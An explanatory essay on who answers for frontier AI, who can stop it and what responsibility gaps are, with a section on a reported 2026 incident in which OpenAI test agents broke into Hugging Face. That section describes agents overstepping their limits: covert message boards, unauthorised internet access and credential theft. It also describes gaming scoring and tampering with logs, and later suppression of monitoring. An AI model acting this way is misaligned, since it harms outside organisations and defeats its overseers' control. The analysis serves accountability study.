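# Who answers for powerful AI, who can stop it, and who may refuse

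## Why are responsibility for AI and the power to stop it moral questions?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models, use them in their own research and sell access to them. Banks, hospitals and ministries act on the models' output. Some models run as AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps with little human direction. The company that builds and trains a model is its developer, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer.

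When a powerful AI system does harm, or looks likely to, people ask who is responsible, who can intervene and who may refuse to take part. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest developers said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Engineers can test whether a model's off switch works, but such tests can't settle who should control the switch or who should answer for leaving the model running.

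### Four senses of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a ship's captain to show how many things people mean by "responsible". The captain gets drunk every night of a voyage, and the ship sinks in the winter storms, killing everyone else aboard. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints the story.

The captain had *role responsibility* before anything went wrong, because keeping passengers and crew safe was his job. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such duties as prospective responsibility, whereas blame looks back at what has already happened. He had *causal responsibility* because his drinking helped to sink the ship, though the storms he blamed may also have been a cause. He had *legal responsibility* because the courts found him guilty of criminal negligence and, in separate civil proceedings, liable for the lives and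 property lost. *Moral responsibility* means that it is fitting to blame him for the deaths, and would be even if no court had heard the case.

A person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. Johnson describes a driver who runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack. She causes the crash, but nobody should blame her. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

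*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI. It argues that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot have duties, be liable or be blameworthy. No legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. An AI system is therefore roughly like the storm in Hart's story, whereas a company can be responsible in all four senses. The claim about choice is open to dispute, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) allows that blame might affect future machines. For current systems, both works look for responsibility among people and organisations. There is a separate dispute about whether some harms leave nobody to blame, a possibility philosophers call the responsibility gap.

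According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophical accounts share three conditions for blame: the person helped to cause the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Hart's captain easily meets all three, but people who work with computers may not. Judges in several US states have used software risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the program calculated them, which makes it harder to say what they could have known. Even the causal condition is hard to apply when many people each contribute a part, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

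### Accountability

A person can be blameworthy without having to answer to anyone, but accountability requires someone to answer to. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A ship's captain who tells his story in a bar owes his listeners no explanation and risks nothing, but at an official inquiry he must answer questions and may lose his licence.

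Bovens argued that accountability requires possible consequences, because without them the actor is merely supplying information. Other scholars thought that explanation and debate were enough. The consequences can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced allegations of nepotism, and the publicity ruined her public image and career. The consequences can also come from someone other than the body that questions the actor. Many ombudsmen can only expose a failing and suggest a remedy, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

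On this definition, transparency alone does not make a developer accountable. A developer that publishes its safety test results is accountable only if a particular body can question it and act on the answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about written records of who approved a model. Such a record creates answerability, the duty to explain a decision, but it creates accountability only if the explanation can lead to correction, institutional change or a sanction.

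Bovens describes accountability as retrospective by nature, but he adds that it also serves prevention, and he counts a forum's veto over a decision among its possible consequences. Holding someone to account after irreversible harm comes too late, but a veto could have helped prevent it.

### Stopping and refusing

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask AI companies who can actually stop a training run, a release or a running agent, rather than just recommend a stop, request a delay or publish a concern. Their models for this power come from other industries. Before a rocket launch, controllers poll every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the launch without anyone having to persuade anyone else. On a Toyota production line, any worker can stop the whole factory by pulling the andon cord, and nobody may punish the worker for it.

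Refusing to do work is different from having the power to stop it. If a Toyota worker puts down her tools and goes home, the line can carry on with somebody in her place. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and said that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He withdrew his own labour, but resigning gave him no authority over the next training run.

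Refusing to work on an AI project and stopping it require different justifications. A person who refuses is deciding about her own conduct, while a person with stop authority, the recognised power to halt training, release or use, also decides for colleagues, investors and customers. It is therefore reasonable to ask where that authority came from and to whom its holder answers, including for failing to use it. Refusing can also mean losing the power to stop a project, as when a board member resigns in protest and gives up a vote that might have blocked it.

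Authority to stop AI is also easy to write into a document. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it. However, they do not want to judge it simply by counting stops, because a good challenge may change a decision before anyone has to stop it.

### From training to use

Several parties handle a model between its first training run and the time a hospital relies on it. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers now combine safeguards during training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Decisions about the model are spread across much the same stages.

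The developer decides whether to train a model. Its staff then make many smaller choices, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, and these may largely determine the result before the model is released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

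A company can start using a model internally before any customer sees it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that with its Astra model, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader use inside the company. The evaluation checks for behaviour that violates human intent.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards for release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

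After a model is released, the choice passes to deployers. A bank or hospital decides whether to use the model and how far to rely on it, and its employees decide whether to act on a particular output. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect most of the decisions that frontier AI affects to be made at this stage. An employee may also give an agent a standing instruction that it keeps carrying out after the employee has moved to another job.

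Outsiders have a smaller role. Independent evaluators can inspect and warn, and governments can regulate within their borders. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. This helped his argument for federal legislation, but it is consistent with the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company's own leaders approve or reject safeguards.

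### Weizenbaum's argument

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to the moral question through his own work. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences back into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it. By 1972 he was warning that "no human is any longer responsible" for a computer's output, which left people with no basis for challenging it.

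In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum considers what computers should do, as distinct from what they can do. In a passage reproduced in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct. He argues that people still ought not to give computers such tasks, because computers reach their answers on a basis no human being should be willing to accept. The limits on the use of computers are therefore, in his words, "statable only in terms of oughts".

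Most of this argument does not depend on computers being weak, so fifty years of progress have not refuted it. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to set a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain. He also held that nobody should yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make them wise. That part does depend on the state of the art, and a better machine could in principle remove the objection.

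McCarthy, a founder of AI research, saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what the patient loses. He feared that a machine's patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, though he gave no evidence for this prediction in his reply. But McCarthy's test, whether the patient gets better, is also a moral standard. The two men disagreed about which standard to apply, and measuring a computer's abilities could not have settled that.

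Weizenbaum was writing about which tasks to hand over to computers, and who should decide that is a further question. He partly answered it in the same reply, where he denied that people need "expert" guidance on moral questions. If where to set the limits is a moral question, skill in building computers gives nobody special authority to set them.

OpenAI's current rules rely on a moral judgement about risk. The risks covered by its *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model materially contributing to more than fifty deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Evaluators can estimate how probable and how severe such an event would be. The company then determines whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and if it is, the company may continue development and release the model to customers. Test results can't settle whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends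 on how much danger some people may impose on others, most of them strangers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues make a related distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control concerns whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. Technical control can exist without institutional control. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Two warships nearby had identified the airliner correctly and could have intervened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed that its automated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they themselves lacked.

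### When nobody can stop the system

A sceptic may object that authority means nothing if the machine will not stop. Manheim and Homewood (2025) give good grounds for this worry in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which sets policy or detects and remedies failures, and they argue that oversight can prevent harm only where somebody also has control. A person assigned to approve a computer's decisions may be there only as a formality. For frontier systems, they write that it is "far from clear" that robust control is possible.

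OpenAI's risk tiers include loss of control, which the company defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The highest tier describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot rule out evasion. These tiers are thresholds, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, so they are not evidence that such a model exists. But AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can already tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response. A successful shutdown test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the model may have recognised the test.

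Much of the objection is right. Institutional control depends on technical control, as Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves accept, and being named on an organisation chart doesn't show that a person can stop anything. It would also be unfair to blame people for failing to do something impossible. Porter and colleagues hold that a role responsibility should be practically achievable. They give the example of expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, which isn't realistic.

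The moral question still stands under this objection, but it applies to an earlier time, when people still had a choice. Suppose Hart's captain was too drunk to steer when the storm hit. He could not have saved the ship at that point, but few would accept this as an excuse, because he could have stayed sober. Similarly, a developer that cannot halt its model, but had reason to foresee the problem, answers for having trained or released the model when it could have held back. Rosenbacke and colleagues also think that meaningful control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can prevent or constrain those decisions beforehand. If that is right, a stop authority that begins at release may begin too late, and the decision to train needs its own stop authority.

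## Was the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face a technical failure or a company's fault?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had told them to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The disclosure came out on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed its part in the attack. In August, by contrast, a coalition of 15 US states said that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model without reasonable controls or oversight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

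Hugging Face was describing the AI agents, while the states were describing OpenAI. If the agents went wrong, engineers need to find out why and train them differently. If OpenAI was at fault, someone there should explain why the tests went ahead and what the staff did about the warnings.

### What happened between May and July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, when the company was training several research models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks. In many of the training environments, the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. On 12 May, one of them left a note for others in an internal service for installing software, which agents then used as a message board. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet.

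By 4 July the agents' traffic had crashed the service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, removed exposed login credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests, which measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do.

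By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Some agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 12 July, agents obtained credentials, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and reached some private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff began to stop the tests. The next day the company linked the agents' activity to the Hugging Face break-in, and it announced the link on 21 July.

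OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. But Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

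### The UN panel's reading

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body appointed by the UN General Assembly, published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief was about this incident, and in it the panel confirmed that no human had directed the individual steps. The panel took the incident as a warning of one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended (misalignment). It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and it reviewed options without recommending any.

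In the press release for the brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", but it did not say who had overlooked them. It was more concerned that agents trained by today's methods may end up with goals nobody gave them, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. Better security might not be enough against such agents, because they could learn how the safeguards work and plan around them.

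Some evidence supports the more serious concern. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had reinforced them.

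The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answers, but they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, which OpenAI's version of the program did not do.

### The reply that the company misbehaved

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system had not failed. They argued that its makers had given agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the people who built the system to the system itself. They also thought the panel did not need contested predictions about catastrophe, because liability for corporate misbehaviour was already reason enough to act.

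Biilmann had made a similar complaint in *Natural pacing through human accountability* (2026). He wrote that if employees at his own company, Netlify, attacked a competitor, even unintentionally, he would find it hard to blame the company's computers. He asked why METR had announced an investigation of "agents' behavior" and not of OpenAI's cyberattack on Hugging Face.

The complaint about wording is fair, but the panel had already conceded part of it. Tucker and colleagues quote its explanation that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, found a similar line in the panel's July report, which called design and deployment decisions the "primary drivers of harm" from systems of influence. The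 critics' stronger objection is that the panel acknowledged the corporate choices but gave most of its attention to the agents.

Their claim that the system did "exactly what it was built to do" goes too far. OpenAI's training may have made the break-in likely, but the company didn't want it, and a gap between what a developer wants and what its training produces is what the panel means by misalignment. Agents in the same tests also behaved differently from one another. According to OpenAI, some read the message board and declined to join in, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Tucker and colleagues sensibly warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as proof of intention, but comparing what the agents did doesn't require deciding whether they intended anything.

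### Who knew, and who let the tests continue

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers did not understand the wider significance of the traffic until an audit in July.

The events in between make this harder to excuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who responded traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Yet OpenAI reports that the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage a week later. In the same account, OpenAI writes that "we restarted" the tests but does not identify who made that decision.

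OpenAI's disclosures fit negligence better than recklessness. Someone who knew that the agents were getting out, understood the danger and ran the tests anyway would have been reckless. A company whose employees each saw part of the problem but never put the parts together is more plausibly negligent, because it failed to learn what it should have known.

However, most of that record comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out the sighting in May and the decision in June not to stop.

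OpenAI has also described its own lapse in two ways. In its technical report, which Axios quotes, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which admits fault in a way the first wording does not.

### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, its rival Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Rosenbacke and colleagues put the later count at four incidents. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Axios reports that Meta has said its models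 also hacked real systems during testing.

Claude did not need to escape, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment had left an internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly took the real companies they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with a "blameless" style of review. Anthropic thereby promised to fix the problems but did not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

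The models' behaviour still made a difference. An older model recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. But if the pattern holds, the same carelessness by a company can do more or less harm depending on how it has trained its model, a possibility that Tucker and colleagues give little weight. They also suspect that laboratories use such episodes to hype their products. Anthropic's disclosure fits that suspicion poorly, since the company reported that Claude had got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

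### What a careful firm would have done

OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about, so it couldn't have fixed them. But by early July its agents had already got around their restrictions more than once, which was a reason to distrust the environment even without knowing what the next flaw would be.

Anthropic also removes safeguards in these tests to measure what a model can do, and writes that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. It seems reasonable, then, to expect a firm that removes a model's safeguards and sets it to attack software to have good evidence that the model can't get out, and to watch it closely in case it does.

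OpenAI did not closely monitor the tests that led to the break-in. It already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. By then it had studied the incident, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

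Other precautions needed no new technology. The team that saw the message board in May could have told the people handling the July outage about it. The on-call staff could have paused the test in June until somebody understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI now expects staff who respond to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

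Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts. It had the advantage of a public warning that OpenAI had issued two days earlier, while OpenAI's staff had no such warning in June.

When California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, a company spokesman responded that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's incidents lend this some support, but a whole industry can be careless. Anthropic's list of what would have helped includes checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs in real time, both of which a laboratory could have done in 2026.

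### Whether the two readings exclude each other

The technical explanation mostly doesn't conflict with blaming the company. Misaligned agents and poor security both contributed to the break-in, and OpenAI was responsible for both because it trained the agents and ran the tests.

OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This supports the panel's view, because the tendency was there in the model, but it also supports the panel's critics, because OpenAI chose to run the test without those protections.

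The two readings do conflict about what to expect next. If this was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, as Tucker and colleagues say, ordinary diligence should prevent most repeats. The panel doubts that it will, because more capable agents may be harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. Monitoring would probably have caught the agents in the July incident, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because those agents wrote out their plans in words a monitor could read.

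A later disclosure supports the panel's worry. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general noted this report in the complaint that Boone describes. Even if the panel is right, the model would not be to blame. Careful testing would no longer be enough, and a developer could be at fault for training a model it had reason to think it could not contain.

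## Can an AI system cause harm for which nobody is to blame?

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is easy to find people who could have acted differently. It would be harder if a company tested a learning system thoroughly, found nothing wrong and released it, and the system then injured someone in a way that nobody expected. If it would be unfair to blame anyone, the case is a responsibility gap.

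Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would make harm for which nobody is to blame more common. Other philosophers have since disputed most of the steps in his argument, and a few think that such a gap would sometimes be welcome.

### Matthias's argument

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine states in the manual how it will behave, and an operator who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

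A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have designed the lift to avoid such errors entirely, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

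The argument rests on three premises:

- It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
- For some of what a learning machine does, no human has enough control or foresight.
- The machine is not a moral agent, so it can't take the blame either.

If these are all true, some of the harm that learning machines do is nobody's fault. Matthias spends most of his article on control and foresight and hardly discusses whether anyone could blame the machine.

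Matthias thinks blameless accidents already happen. If a NASA technician is steering a Mars rover by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive and loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society absorbs the loss. But he expects learning machines to make such cases far more common. He also thinks people won't give these machines up, since tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs. That leaves a choice between blaming people unfairly and finding a new way to deal with harm that is nobody's fault.

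### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. In his example, an aircraft flown by an AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. The system assessed the situation correctly and had reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI system does it.

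If the programmers told the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. Sparrow also thinks that a truly autonomous weapon can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for blame. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and Sparrow grants that this comparison may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks blaming the officer would mean holding someone responsible for decisions they didn't control.

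Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because otherwise each side treats its enemies "like vermin". Matthias agrees that there is a responsibility gap, but he thinks people can't do without learning machines.

His case against blaming the officer depends on a kind of autonomy that goes beyond unpredictability, and he admits that its nature remains "somewhat mysterious". He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but isn't fully responsible for them. If the comparison holds, it weakens his case. Most people would blame a commander who sent armed children into a village for the killings that followed, even if he couldn't control the children.

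If deploying the weapon is wrong, as Sparrow concludes, then whoever deploys it is to blame for something, which is in tension with his claim that nobody is to blame. Sparrow could answer that blame for sending the machine into battle is different from blame for killing these particular prisoners.

### Whether blame requires control and foresight

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) states the foresight requirement more carefully than Matthias does. A person can be to blame if she knew what might happen or if she *should have known*, and philosophers disagree about when someone should have known. According to Michael Zimmerman, ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks it is enough that the ignorance came from the person's own beliefs, desires and dispositions.

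An engineer who never thinks of testing a model in unusual conditions is blameless on Zimmerman's view unless she knowingly cut a corner at some point, but on Sher's view she may be to blame simply because the carelessness was hers. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends partly on a general dispute about blame for carelessness.

Some philosophers deny that blame requires control. Robert Adams and Angela Smith point out that people blame one another for unjustified anger, although nobody chooses to be angry. Smith holds that a person is responsible for whatever reflects her own judgements about right and wrong. Goetze doubts that this closes the responsibility gap, because a drone's developer may be horrified by what it did and may have tried to prevent it. The drone's behaviour then doesn't reflect the developer's judgement. Blame does seem to require some control, at least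 for harm that a person neither wanted nor approved of.

### Releasing a system that nobody can predict

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that a person can be culpable for deciding to use an unpredictable system. Its examples are a commander who knowingly sends such a system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians, and a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Matthias treats unpredictability as an excuse, but it is a reason to blame someone who knew about it beforehand.

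Matthias rejects a statistical version of this point because, even if 97% of lifts perform close to their best, a particular lift may still make mistakes. This is true, but blame doesn't require anyone to predict a particular harm. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, and people still blame him because he knew the kind of risk he was taking.

His argument is also weaker for today's language models than for his lift. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, usually stay fixed after release, so the developer can test the same model that customers will use. But the model may encounter situations that no test covered, especially when it acts as an agent.

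Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without properly advertising its dangers, but he adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. Much of his argument depends on this claim, because releasing a risky machine is easier to justify if people need it and nothing safer exists.

His own examples differ on this point. In one, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. A toy doesn't need to gallop, so the manufacturer could have limited its speed without foreseeing why it would run. In another, a system diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If the alternative is no diagnosis, releasing the system seems justified, and a false alarm may be nobody's fault.

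People can therefore be blamed for knowingly releasing an unpredictable system only if the risk they took was unreasonable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are also more hesitant to blame the technologists who develop a system than the managers, who usually have more say over whether to release it.

### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps, which they call the *culpability gap*. Their example is a crash involving an automated car. The driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers and traffic regulators all influence how the car behaves, and the car may also learn from other drivers' data. The crash was avoidable, but each party may have a good excuse, because none could have predicted or prevented it alone.

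A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can't explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI model may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, and the model's designers may not know either. Explaining a decision in this way need not lead to any consequences, so this is a gap in answerability more than in accountability as Bovens defines it.

Public officials also have a duty to explain their decisions to citizens, and failure to do so creates a *public accountability gap*. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain its mistakes. Caseworkers who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion over such decisions, but much of it has passed to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

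An *active responsibility gap* arises when people don't know their duty to prevent harm or can't fulfill it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy or political freedom isn't her job. Soldiers may understand the laws of war but still use an AI weapon illegally because they have had too little training to resist pressure from their superiors.

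Only the culpability gap leaves nobody to blame. The manager may well deserve blame for failing to see her duty, and so may officials who buy software they can't explain. Calling these failures "gaps" stretches the word, but the classification shows that finding a culprit doesn't close every gap. If a court punishes the contractor behind a faulty benefits system, the people who lost their benefits may still not know why.

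### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps through *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with van den Hoven in 2018. It sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing, and doesn't require a person to steer the machine or approve each action.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The system includes the people and organisations around the machine, so the machine itself doesn't have to understand the reasons if the humans can. A self-driving car might meet this condition if it had its own lane and signs it could read. An autonomous weapon on a present-day battlefield probably would not, because the morally important features of the situation are too hard for it to interpret.

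*Tracing* means that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use knows enough about what the system can and can't do. That person also understands that others may fairly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and can fulfil that role.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea to a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian. The legal process treated the operator on board as the person in control, because she could have intervened. They find this too simple, because Uber had chosen to test features that were not yet safe on a public road, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. In their view, both bear some of the blame and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

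The case also shows a difficulty with the tracking condition. The car responded to some human reasons, namely Uber's wish to develop its technology and Arizona's wish for investment, but not to the pedestrian's interest in staying alive. Almost everyone would agree that this interest should have come first, but the tracking condition assumes that moral judgement rather than supplying it.

The tracing condition is more useful before an accident than after one. Before deployment, an organisation can check whether it has someone who understands the system well enough. If nobody did, blaming a person because their name was on a form would be scapegoating. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's employees each saw only part of what its agents were doing, which is the kind of arrangement the condition rules out. A company that runs a powerful system without anyone who meets the condition can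 be to blame for that, even if no individual could have foreseen the harm.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame for some of the harm autonomous systems do, but argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for it anyway. Goetze compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had not understood something about being a parent.

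Goetze finds a similar connection between professionals and the systems they create. Because of this connection, the professional owes the victim a response even if she did nothing wrong. This duty differs from legal liability without fault, which settles who has to pay but not how that person should behave towards the victim. Goetze also applies the argument to praise. If nobody is responsible for the harm an AI system does, it is unclear why its makers should take credit for the good it does.

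Other philosophers treat taking responsibility as voluntary. Nyholm, Lang and Blumenthal-Barby, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, propose that the people involved choose to take some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does.

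If someone agreed in advance to take the blame for whatever a military robot does, victims would at least have somebody to address. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, just as confessing doesn't make an innocent man guilty. The arrangement may also do little to prevent harm if the person who signs can't influence how the robot behaves. It would work better if she could keep the robot out of battle, because she would then have a strong reason to find out what it might do.

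Goetze avoids this problem by calling for repair rather than blame. It is less clear that the professionals should bear this duty. An engineer can apologise, but her employer has the money to compensate victims and the power to withdraw the product. Parents usually have both a special connection to the child and the means to put things right, but in a company these often belong to different parties.

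### The wish to punish someone

People may want to see somebody punished even when nobody deserves it. John Danaher described this mismatch, now known as the *retribution gap*, in 2016. According to *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024), Danaher observed that the public expects the law to manage its urge for retribution. If a machine causes harm and the courts can find no suitable person to punish, people may lose trust in the rule of law. Danaher also saw a risk that they would look for a scapegoat.

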